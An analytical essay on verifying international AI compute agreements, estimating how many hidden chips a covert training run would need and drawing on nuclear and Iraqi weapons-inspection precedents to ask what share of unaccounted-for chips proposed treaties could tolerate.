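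OpenAI's research share also covered other models, so 30 is too high a figure for developing just one. But Epoch AI found that in 2024 most of the company's research computing went to experiments rather than final runs, and it sees the same pattern at other developers. If "most" means more than half, the whole effort takes more than twice as much computing as the final runs.

Spending on experiments can grow even while final runs shrink. GPT-5's final run was smaller than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more computing power in total. OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

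A covert project could manage with fewer experiments than a company competing at the frontier. Some developers of open models have published detailed accounts of their training, and a project that copies their methods doesn't have to repeat the experiments behind them. It could also move some of the work onto declared chips. For example, it could generate artificial data by running an existing model, which Scher and colleagues' agreement would allow, and inspectors might not be able to tell what the data was for. But the methods that let Anthropic train its recent models with so little compute are not public. A government would have to steal them or run experiments to rediscover them.

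Failures also increase the amount of computing a project needs. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a broken chip usually wastes hours of work rather than the whole run. A flaw in the data or the design may not be noticed until much later. If a project finds one halfway through and has to start again, it will do 50 percent more computing than planned.

All this extra work adds chip-days, but it need not add chips. A patient project can run its experiments first and then use the same machines for the final run. For a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the number of H100-equivalents would be:

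| Total computing, as a multiple of the final run | 100 days | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (final run only) | 11,700 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 23,400 | 6,400 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 58,500 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| 30 | 351,000 | 96,000 | 48,000 |

A multiple between 2 and 5 seems the most plausible for a government that copies much of what others have done. If the government took two years, it would need between 3,200 and 8,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than the simplest estimate for a 100-day run. Someone in a hurry would need several times that estimate.

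Running the finished model may not require more chips, because the training chips become available once training ends. OpenAI served around a billion users with roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents, so at the same rate an office of 10,000 people would need about nine. A government would more likely want thousands of copies working around the clock on research or software, which takes far more computing power per user.

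Nesov's guess for Opus 4 allows a rough estimate of how many copies of a model its training cluster could run. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 450 billion active parameters needs about 9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Training it in 100 days would take about 8,500 H100s. Generating text is usually less efficient than training, but even at 10 percent utilisation those chips would produce about 1.9 million tokens a second. That is enough for about 37,000 copies working continuously at 50 tokens a second each.

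### Matching the frontier or passing the limit

A project could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with 117 chips but might gain little by doing so. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded that amount of training computation, according to Scher and colleagues, and anyone can download many of them. A secret model trained with the same methods would probably be worse than a free one.

Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model, and because they wanted a buffer against better algorithms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers much larger efforts, which it defines as thousands of chips running for several months. Two thousand H100s running for 100 days would perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an inspection system built for that scale could easily miss a run that barely exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP.

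To gain a real advantage, a covert project would have to produce a better model than its rivals already have. Without an agreement, rivals' models improve quickly. OpenAI trained GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited by Transformer. Those chips would be equivalent to roughly 8,000 H100s. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, using 16-bit speeds, that by December 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs of that size in a month.

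If an agreement worked, other developers' models would stop improving. A covert project could then take five years to overtake the best model of 2026 and still end up ahead, so being slow would matter much less to it than it does to a company in a race.

The number of chips then depends on whose methods the project has. With methods like those behind GPT-6 Astra, it would need about 105,000 H100s for 100 days to catch up. Anthropic's experience suggests far fewer might be enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心. But Kaplan adds that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A covert project with 11,700 chips could repeat one of Anthropic's runs if it had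 the methods, but it would take much longer than Anthropic to do the research behind them.

Readers of the announcement disagreed about what it means for agreements on computing power. backslashN called it "really bad news" for most proposals that rely on checking computing power. One of these, Plan A, would have developers publish their advances in algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a frontier model, clusters smaller than the plan assumed would be dangerous. Another commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long as the plan projected.

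Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities take. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the methods that became available later in 2026 are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more. This is a fair point about the size of the run, but it shouldn't reassure inspectors much, because even 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP spread over two years would take only about 4,800 H100s at the baseline settings.

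A covert project could also start with an existing model and improve it with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet o1 scored 142.5 to GPT-4o's 127 on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI capability index, according to 机器之心. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than either at predicting text but scored only 137. Much of o1's advantage must therefore have come after pretraining.

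Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. Twelve H100s could reach it in 100 days. It is unclear how much a project could improve a model with so little computing, since reinforcement learning at the frontier can now take far more. But the project could start with a very strong model. A government that stole the parameters of GPT-6 Astra would not have to repeat its training run, so it would not need to build the hidden cluster of 105,000 chips that inspectors might be looking for.

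## Unaccounted material in nuclear and Iraqi weapons inspections

Even the best register of chips will at some point fail to match what inspectors count, and they will have to decide whether the difference is an error or a hidden cluster. Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for half a century, and inspectors in Iraq faced it in 2003, when several governments wrongly took a gap in the records as a sign of hidden weapons.

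### Material unaccounted for

At a nuclear plant, material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the stock in the account books and the stock actually present, as the European Nuclear Society defines it in *Material unaccounted for*:

MUF = book stock − measured stock

The book stock is what the plant held at its last inventory, plus everything that has come in since, minus everything that has gone out. These amounts come from weighing, sampling and chemical analysis, all of which have some error, so even an honest plant almost never has a MUF of exactly zero. The MUF is negative if the operator measures more material than the book stock.

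The IAEA judges whether unaccounted material matters by comparing the amount with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that an advisory group of technical experts proposed numbers for the agency's detection goals in 1977. A significant quantity is based on how much material a bomb requires, so it is the same for a small laboratory as for the largest plant.

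The goals also set a time limit of one month for inspectors to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, because turning pure plutonium compounds into metal bomb parts would take an estimated one to three weeks.

### One percent of the plutonium at Rokkasho

The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of spent reactor fuel a year, from which it would extract several tonnes of plutonium. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated how much of this could disappear before the accounts revealed it. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the formula:

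*E* = 3.29 × *δ* × *A*

Here *A* is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between inventories, *δ* is the relative error in measuring it, and *E* is the smallest loss that inspectors can expect to detect. To keep false alarms to 5 percent, inspectors must ignore any shortfall smaller than 1.645 standard errors. To be detected 95 percent of the time, a real loss must exceed that threshold by another 1.645 standard errors, which gives the factor of 3.29.

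With an error of 1 percent and one inventory a year, Miller's result was 246 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities. This implies that the plant would process about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium a year, with a standard error of 75 kilograms. The alarm would go off at a shortfall of about 123 kilograms. If someone took 8 kilograms, one bomb's worth, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

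To detect 8 kilograms this way, the plant would have to reduce its measurement error to about 0.03 percent. Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, notes that in 2001 the IAEA still expected an error of 1 percent.

For a time the agency judged large plants by a looser standard, based on what their instruments could realistically detect. It dropped this standard from its criteria in 1991, and Lyman suspects that the change helped conceal how poorly the accounting worked. The looser standard made the instruments' limits plain, but a standard based on what inspectors can measure may have little to do with what is safe.

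A thief who knows the margin of error can also take amounts small enough to fall within it. The IAEA lists "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for) among the ways to conceal a theft, and uses the term "protracted diversion" for taking small amounts until they add up to a significant quantity.

### Where the missing plutonium was

Large gaps have appeared at several plants, and operators have usually attributed them to ordinary causes rather than theft. By 1994, a plutonium fuel factory at Tokai, Japan, had about 69 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for, more than eight significant quantities. Powder had stuck to the equipment and collected in cracks. The operator could measure this residue in place, but only with an error of about 15 percent, or 10 kilograms, so inspectors could not rule out that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing.

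The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed work chambers and measure the powder directly. The operator refused until a campaign group made the gap public, then spent $100 million cleaning and replacing equipment. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kilograms, which could still have been more than a significant quantity.

At the reprocessing plant on the same site, the gap built up over 25 years. In January 2003 Japan said the plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than reactor operators estimated they had sent. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to scraps of fuel casing and 29 to radioactive decay, leaving 59 unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these figures so precisely.

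A real loss can also go unnoticed for a long time. At the Thorp plant at Sellafield in England, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, almost 24 significant quantities, onto the floor of a sealed area. The loss grew for eight months before anyone noticed, although the operator had described its accounts as close to real time. The accounting staff still noticed it before the safety staff, who had several broken instruments.

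### What inspectors added

Inspectors can detect smaller losses by balancing the accounts more often. About 144 kilograms of plutonium would pass through Rokkasho in a week, and by Miller's formula, a weekly balance could detect a loss of about 5 kilograms. But a full inventory takes about a week, so inspectors have to estimate what is in the pipes and tanks while the plant is running, which introduces new errors. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, weekly balances would also produce two or three false alarms a year. And a thief could still take 150 grams a week undetected, which adds up to 8 kilograms in a year.

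Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, write that the planners of the Rokkasho inspections always knew that measurement alone could not detect the loss of one significant quantity. The inspectors therefore also check that the plant is operating as its owner says. They installed more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras, and helped calibrate almost 100 tanks. They check the material in process about three times a month, analyse samples in an on-site laboratory, and can visit at short notice. Before workers sealed the radioactive areas, inspectors recorded the pipework with a laser scanner so they could check for later changes.

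These measures help because a thief would have to falsify many records consistently. At an earlier plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, inspectors copied readings for 25 tanks from the operator's paper charts. The operator could have altered one chart fairly easily, but liquid that leaves one tank has to turn up in another, so the operator would have had to alter several charts to match.

Chip inspectors could similarly compare the register with a hall's electricity use and its suppliers' deliveries. But according to Lyman, the team that designed the Rokkasho system considered full cooperation from Japan and the plant's operator the most important reason for its success. A government hiding chips would not cooperate fully.

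### Iraq's missing weapons

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, supervised by a new inspection body, UNSCOM. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, recounts this history in a working document, *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003). Iraq kept some of its weapons for about two months. It later said it had destroyed them in the summer of 1991, without inspectors present, along with most of the records. Inspectors had declarations of what Iraq had made, but they could not establish how much it had destroyed.

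Inspectors also had good reason to distrust Iraq, which denied until July 1995 that it had ever had an offensive biological programme. It had disguised its main production plant, Al Hakam, as a civilian factory. Within two years of starting construction there, Iraq had produced more than 27,000 litres of biological agent. Because Iraq had declared no programme, inspectors had no accounts to check and worked from suppliers' information, intelligence reports, interviews and document searches. A month after Iraq's admission, the former head of its weapons industry defected, and Iraq handed over boxes of papers from his chicken farm.

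Inspectors found some of the gaps by comparing documents. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council about an Iraqi air force document that put the number of chemical bombs dropped between 1983 and 1988 at 13,000. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500. The other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

UNMOVIC sorted about 100 open questions into 29 groups. Blix's list also included the questions of how much anthrax and VX nerve agent Iraq had made and what had happened to it, according to UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles* (2003). UNMOVIC put the burden of proof on Iraq. It treated the questions as open because evidence was missing or, in a few cases, contradicted Iraq's account. It reported that inspections had so far detected no banned chemical or biological activity from 1998 to 2002. On 7 March the head of the IAEA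 reported "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association.

The American government used the same list to argue that Iraq was still a threat. On 11 March, just over a week before the invasion, the White House's *Global Message* (2003) publicised the 29 groups of unresolved issues, including the gaps in Iraq's lists of weapons staff. Iraq had named fewer than 132 people who had worked on chemical weapons, while UNMOVIC's databases listed more than 325 at a single site.

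The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production. It thought Iraq had probably destroyed its remaining biological agent in 1991 and 1992, but it could not document all of the destruction, even though it could search the country freely and question captured officials. The New York Times reported in 2014 that troops had later found roughly 5,000 old chemical shells, warheads and bombs, all made before 1991, so some of the missing weapons had never been destroyed.

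Because Iraq had destroyed weapons without keeping records, its books would have had a gap whether or not it was hiding more. Suppose, for illustration, that a country with hidden weapons would certainly show such a gap, and that a country that had destroyed all its weapons but kept poor records would show one 90 percent of the time. Someone who first put the chance of hidden weapons at 50 percent should then raise it only to 53 percent after seeing a gap. The 6,500 missing bombs could therefore be very weak evidence of 6,500 hidden ones.

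Inspectors should still investigate such gaps. Iraq hid a biological programme for four years, and suspicion helped to expose it. Inspectors knew from the gap where to look, but they needed more time to find out what had happened. Iraq was excavating a disposal site in March 2003 to help establish how much it had destroyed there.

### South Africa's uranium

South Africa also had a gap equivalent to several bombs, which inspectors resolved without a crisis. The country had built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. By the time inspectors arrived, it had melted the bomb material into ingots and put them in a safe, as the inspector Demetrius Perricos recalled in an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory. Inspectors could weigh the ingots, but they also had to find out whether there were any others.

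The IAEA team tested whether the declared inventory was complete by reconstructing what the enrichment plants could have produced. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and waste with less. All the uranium-235 that goes in must end up in the product, the waste or the equipment. Inspectors who know what went in and what is in the waste can therefore calculate how much product the plant made.

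In 1992 the team found no evidence that anything was missing from the inventory, but its balances for two plants showed apparent discrepancies. The IAEA reported in 1993 that the team had made four more visits and rechecked the historical operating records. According to the Mail & Guardian, a South African spokesman later said the agency was satisfied that the inventory matched the plant's capacity and operating history.

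An uncertainty of about 16 percent in the uranium-235 content of the waste made the estimate of past production uncertain by 256 kilograms of uranium-235, about ten significant quantities. Cochran (1993), in *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, still found an unexplained difference equal to two bombs' worth of material.

South Africa's gap was not trivial when measured in bombs. Its case differed from Iraq's because the production plants and their records still existed, so inspectors could test the government's account against evidence that would have been hard to fake. South Africa also wanted to be believed, and it had no recent history of deceiving the same inspectors.

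Records from chip factories and their suppliers could serve the same purpose as South Africa's operating logs. Chips that owners scrapped before an agreement would be more like Iraq's weapons. An honest company that threw out 5,000 old chips in 2024 and kept no receipts might never be able to prove it.

In its working document, UNMOVIC listed what Iraq could do to resolve each group of questions, partly so that nobody could keep demanding new evidence. Where a question could not be resolved, UNMOVIC suggested that stronger monitoring might make up for the uncertainty. An agreement on chips could likewise specify in advance which documents would count as proof that a chip was scrapped, and allow extra inspections of owners who have none.

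### Chips are easier to count than plutonium

Inspectors have to measure the plutonium in a reprocessing plant because it is a bulk material that flows, sticks to pipes and ends up in waste. Chips are separate items with serial numbers, so they can be counted. If a hall should contain 10,000 chips and contains 9,992, eight are missing, and the register shows which ones. A larger fleet takes longer to count, but counting doesn't introduce an unavoidable error of 1 percent.

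Public estimates of chip production have errors more like Rokkasho's, but chipmakers' own records would remove most of them. The rest would come from typing mistakes, broken chips, undocumented resale and deliberate deception.

The treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles may therefore be a closer precedent than plutonium accounting. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how several of these treaties used declared numbers and locations, serial numbers and visits by inspectors. Under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the two sides destroyed more than 2,600 of them. Russia later broke that treaty with a new missile, and the United States publicly accused it about five years after the missile's development began. Five years after the accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles.

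But missiles number in the thousands, and armies do not resell them. There are tens of millions of AI chips, many held by private companies that can sell them to anyone. Each sale can introduce an honest error into the records, so a chip register would probably have many more innocent gaps than a missile register.

Counting declared material also doesn't help inspectors find undeclared sites. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive IAEA inspection. States that wanted weapons tended to build secret facilities instead. Inspectors began investigating such sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq after 1991, they had unusual powers because the country had lost the Gulf War. A perfect count of declared chips might encourage a government to acquire undeclared ones.

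Unaccounted chips become less of a concern with age, because they break down and fall behind newer models. Most plutonium lasts for thousands of years, so a gap in the accounts from 1980 could still conceal enough for a bomb. If chips' performance per watt keeps improving 1.6-fold a year, a five-year-old chip will use about ten times as much electricity as a new one for the same work. Baker therefore suggests keeping retired chips in monitored storage until they are obsolete, so that it matters less if someone steals them on the way to destruction.

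The ageing of missing chips helps inspectors less if the agreement bans runs above a fixed size. An old H100 that still works is as fast as it was when new, so a banned run needs no more of them than before. An inspector could safely write off missing chips once they had probably broken down, but not merely because better ones were on sale.

### Margins that add up

Baker also points out that the margins inspectors accept at each step can together exceed what the agreement can tolerate. Baker's hypothetical inspection system covers six ways to obtain hidden chips: under-reporting a factory's output, running undeclared machines in a declared factory, building a secret factory, and taking chips from data centres or storage, from shipments, or from sites where owners destroy them.

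Suppose 20,000 hidden chips would be too many. If inspectors designed each of the six checks to catch losses of 20,000 or more, a government could get slightly fewer past each check and hide almost 120,000 in total. To keep the total below 20,000, each check would have to catch losses of about 3,300.

Inspectors have to add the margins in full, because a government that knew them could use them all in the same direction. Random errors would partly cancel out, since some would be too high and others too low. Six independent errors of 20,000 would typically combine to about 49,000.

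Detecting that 3,300 chips are absent from a register takes about six times as many random checks as detecting that 20,000 are. Small losses can also add up. If inspectors dismissed a loss of 3,300 chips each year as too small to matter, a government could collect 20,000 in a little over six years, much as the gap at Tokai grew to 206 kilograms.

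## Margins in proposed agreements

None of the main proposals for limiting AI through computing power appears to state what share of the world's chips could be missing before the limits stopped working. They set other limits, such as the size of a training run or how many chips can be kept in one place without registration. Those limits imply an accounting tolerance, the quantity of unaccounted-for chips an agreement accepts. For the strictest limits, this tolerance is less than a thousandth of a percent of the world's stock of chips.

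Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cap the size of training runs. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, both set it at 10²⁷ FLOP. The other four proposals focus on methods of checking compliance and leave the limits open. They include *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which analyses several possible agreements under pessimistic technical and political assumptions.

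Inspectors would need both a production count and a register of locations to work out how many chips are missing. By Koopmanschap and Barten's tally, only five of the eight proposals provide for both. *A Narrow Path* includes a register but no tracking of production, so its inspectors would know how many chips owners had declared but not how many there should be. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose production tracking but no register of locations.

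Negotiators could still add a tolerance. Scher and colleagues call many of their figures best guesses that need further study. They note that nuclear inspectors settle such details with each country separately, outside the main treaty.

### Lots of sixteen

Scher and colleagues are the most specific about what owners must register. Their draft covers any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, if the chips are in the same place, have fast links between them or work together over a network. Each country would declare the location, type and quantity of the chips in every such cluster, with serial numbers where available. It would update this information at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Smaller sets could stay unregistered where they are, as long as nobody combined them.

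The threshold is 16 chips because very few individuals own that many (they cost about $500,000 in 2025) and because 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But the threshold limits only the size of each unregistered lot, not the number of lots. One percent of a stock of 20.2 million chips is 202,000 chips, or about 12,600 lots of 16, which could all legally stay off the register if their owners kept them apart.

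Eight of these lots, worth about $4 million, could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 91 days if linking them did not reduce efficiency. About 7,300 lots could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Linking them would break the agreement, but the register would not reveal it. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to come down to eight H100-equivalents. That would double the number of lots needed for a given run without reducing the number of chips that could legally stay off the register.

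They considered requiring owners to register every chip but decided against it. They don't expect many loose chips to be unaccounted for once all the larger clusters are registered, and they rely on whistleblowers and on governments' "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. This is plausible, since most AI chips are in large data centres. But they don't estimate how many loose chips there are, and the agreement would not produce an estimate.

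In April 2026 MIRI tightened the definition, because a project could have trained a model across thousands of small sites, each below the limit. If inspectors had found one site, its owner could have denied doing anything forbidden. The draft now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s. An H200 is as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so an unregistered cluster could contain at most nine H200s. MIRI estimates that secretly training a frontier-scale model this way would now cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites. The draft still doesn't limit the total number of chips in unregistered clusters.

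### Registration in stages

The appendix's timetable for finding existing clusters would temporarily allow more chips to go unaccounted for. By day 100, authorities would be monitoring every cluster above 100 H100-equivalents, but they would have until the second year to find those between 16 and 100. The agreement's main text is stricter and requires countries to register every covered cluster within 120 days.

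A cluster of 100 H100s would take 117 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the main text, its owner would have to register it at about the time it finished a forbidden run. The cluster could do six times the permitted amount of training before its owner had to register it under the two-year timetable.

Scher and colleagues would register the largest clusters first because these could break the limit soonest and are easiest to find. They use a statistical model of cluster sizes to show that most chips would be registered early, even though most clusters would not. They acknowledge that registering clusters in stages gives governments more opportunities to hide chips. Their draft forbids owners from splitting up a cluster to avoid registration, but inspectors could enforce this only if they knew the cluster had existed.

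### Limits in thousands of chips

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti would also cap processing speed at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and Aguirre at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. These caps equal about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed, or half as many at 8-bit speed. Both proposals would require licences at a hundredth of the cap, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s at 16-bit speed.

At 50 percent utilisation, a cluster at Miotti's cap would take more than six years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, while one at Aguirre's would take less than eight months. Speed caps could therefore delay a forbidden training run considerably, provided nobody combined several clusters. But 200,000 missing chips would be enough for 20 clusters at Miotti's cap, and capping the speed of each cluster would not limit how many clusters a government could hide.

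*Verifying International Agreements on AI* comes closer to limiting what one actor can have. It counts chips in many places as one cluster if a single entity controls them. Its scope starts at thousands of chips, and 2,000 would be 0.01 percent of the world's stock. The paper adds that it may be practical to check only much larger projects, with hundreds of thousands of chips. A limit of 200,000 would be 1 percent of the stock. The method therefore fits tolerances that differ by a factor of 100, and the paper leaves the choice to policymakers.

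One proposal is a safety margin that keeps small violations of different kinds from adding up, for example by halving the limit each time inspectors divide their task. If 10,000 chips in secret use would be too many overall, inspectors would allow 5,000 for declared activity that is false or forbidden and 5,000 for undeclared activity. They would then split the second 5,000 evenly between undeclared work in known clusters and work in hidden clusters, which leaves 2,500 chips for hidden clusters, or about 0.012 percent of the stock.

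Inspectors must also decide how certain they need to be. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives 90 percent confidence as an example of what they might accept. If they were 90 percent sure of each of those four parts, and the parts were independent, they would be only about 66 percent sure that a country was complying overall. To be 90 percent sure overall, they would need to be about 97 percent sure of each part.

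In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) set a looser standard. They propose attaching a secure processor to each new AI chip to report or restrict what the chip does. Older chips would be counted in a census based on chipmakers' records and any government registers. They think the census could reduce the missing computing power to a level comparable with "other marginal sources", such as consumer graphics cards, which they would probably exempt.

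They expect very high coverage because a fairly small number of multinational companies own most of the chips and keep records for export controls. They concede that a census could not conclusively rule out secret government data centres, since a government might press companies to falsify their records.

It makes little sense to hunt for the last few data-centre chips while ignoring gaming cards with as much computing power, but the two would not be equally risky. Consumer cards have a great many owners, and Aarne and Petrie themselves think anyone who bought up a large share would be easy to notice. A government's hidden chips, however, may already be in one building.

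Some newer plans would slow AI development rather than stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These rules apply to known developers, so a government could enforce them without counting the world's chips, but they would not reveal a project that another government was hiding.

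### The tolerable share

The largest tolerable share of missing chips, *s*, depends on the number of chips that a forbidden run takes (*N*), the world's stock (*S*) and the fraction of the missing chips that one actor can gather (*c*):

*s* = *N* ÷ (*S* × *c*)

The following table uses a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents and 100-day runs in 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilisation. The last three columns show the tolerable share of missing chips if one actor can gather all, half or a tenth of them.

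| Size of run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed | All | Half | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 117 | 0.0006% | 0.0012% | 0.006% |
| 10²⁵ | 1,170 | 0.006% | 0.012% | 0.06% |
| 10²⁶ | 11,700 | 0.06% | 0.12% | 0.6% |
| 10²⁷ | 117,000 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 6% |
| 10²⁸ | 1.17 million | 6% | 12% | 58% |

The right fraction would be half if two rival governments each had half of the missing chips. It might be a tenth if smuggled chips were spread among many small buyers, at least until a government ordered the buyers to hand over their chips.

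Real gaps have been larger than most of these shares. The median estimate for chips smuggled into China is 3 percent of the stock, or 606,000 chips, which is five times as many as a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes. A gap of that size would be tolerable under a 10²⁷ FLOP limit only if no actor could gather more than about 19 percent of the missing chips. The maximum would be about 2 percent under a 10²⁶ limit and 0.02 percent, or roughly 120 chips, under a 10²⁴ limit.

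If about 5 percent of chips were unaccounted for, which is the size of Epoch AI's mistake over Oracle's chips, an actor with more than 12 percent of the missing chips could break a 10²⁷ FLOP limit. Only a limit of 10²⁸ FLOP, larger than any known training run, would hold if one actor had all the missing chips, whether the gap was 3 or 5 percent.

A government that spent two years on a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, including experiments, would need only 32,000 to 80,000 H100-equivalents. The tolerable share of unaccounted-for chips would then be 0.16 to 0.4 percent, rather than 0.6 percent.

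The strictest limit includes a safety buffer, so breaking it is not necessarily dangerous. If danger began at 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, inspectors could focus on ruling out a cluster of 11,700 chips and accept that they might miss some smaller violations.

The buffer would last only as long as the agreement held back research on algorithms. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the start would take 10²⁴ after about four years. By then, 117 chips would be enough to train a dangerous model in 100 days.

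### The same number of chips in different countries

A worldwide percentage is a poor guide to how accurate a count must be in any one country. American hyperscalers own about 14 million H100-equivalents, so hiding 117,000 would mean concealing 0.8 percent of their stock. China had perhaps 1.8 million at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones, so the same number would be 6.5 percent of its stock.

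Inspectors would therefore need a more accurate count in the United States than in China to rule out a hidden cluster of the same size. China would still be hard to check. Given Epoch AI's range for smuggling, its total could be from about 1.4 to 2.7 million, and the gap between those figures is more than ten times the size of the hidden cluster.

Scher and colleagues expect each of the two governments to assume that the other is hiding chips. A single worldwide tolerance could make this worse, because each government might suspect the other of using all of it. Separate tolerances for each country would avoid the problem, but they would have to cover chips that one country's companies own in another, such as American-owned chips in Malaysia.

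### A growing stock

If chip sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, a tolerance of 1 percent will allow more than a million chips to go unaccounted for by the end of 2027.

| End of year | Stock (millions) | One percent of the stock | Tolerable share for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20.2 | 202,000 | 0.58% |
| 2026 | 45 | 450,000 | 0.26% |
| 2027 | 108 | 1.08 million | 0.11% |

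The last column assumes that one actor has all the missing chips. A government that gathered 1 percent of the stock could do a 100-day run of 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025 and 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027. An agreement that allowed 1 percent to go missing would therefore let a hidden project grow fivefold in two years, even if inspectors always met their target.

An agreement could slow this growth. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that new chips replaced ageing ones and added only modestly to the stock. The number of chips in any given percentage of the stock would then grow slowly. But chip sales would continue to grow while governments negotiated, so a percentage that seemed safe in the first draft could be too generous by the time they signed.

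The percentage can also mislead in the opposite direction. If inspectors cannot find 200,000 of 20 million chips but register every chip made afterward, the missing share falls from 1 percent to less than 0.2 percent by the time the stock reaches 108 million. An annual report could present this as steady progress even though inspectors had found none of the missing chips.

### Number or proportion

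Scher and colleagues defend searching for old chips against the objection that new ones will soon outnumber them. They argue that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", not just from their proportion of the stock. A hidden cluster of 117,000 H100s can do the same training run whether the rest of the world has 20 million chips or 100 million.

Aarne and Petrie make the best case for judging hidden chips by comparison with declared ones. They expect developers with more computing power to stay ahead of those with less, because better algorithms usually help both. The leaders could then use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. On this view, an agreement has to govern the most advanced projects at any given time, not maintain a fixed limit forever. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly argues that preventing runs of a given size indefinitely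 is probably not viable, and proposes using verification to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

On the comparative view, 200,000 hidden chips matter less if the leading developers have millions. That many chips would equal about a sixth of the computing power available to Anthropic at the end of 2025, but only about 3 percent if Anthropic's computing power grew fivefold and the hidden cluster did not grow. Which view is right depends largely on what the agreement allows declared projects to do.

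#### Under a halt

A hidden project can work slowly during a halt and still end up ahead, so the risk depends on how many chips are hidden and how long they can run.

Companies could still use existing models for defence, and a government might have millions of declared chips running them. But Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can always keep up. They give biological weapons as a possible example of a technology that is easier to attack with than to defend against. In such a case, a hundred times as many declared chips might not help much.

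The tolerable number of missing chips would also fall if researchers working in secret, or others the agreement failed to stop, improved their methods. If those methods became three times as efficient each year, inspectors would have to find two-thirds of the remaining missing chips every year to keep the same protection.

#### Under a cap

Under a cap, developers can train models only up to a fixed size. The leaders cannot stay ahead by using more chips for a single run, so a hidden project can overtake them by exceeding the cap. This again makes the absolute number of unaccounted-for chips more important, but a run that barely exceeds the cap may bring little advantage.

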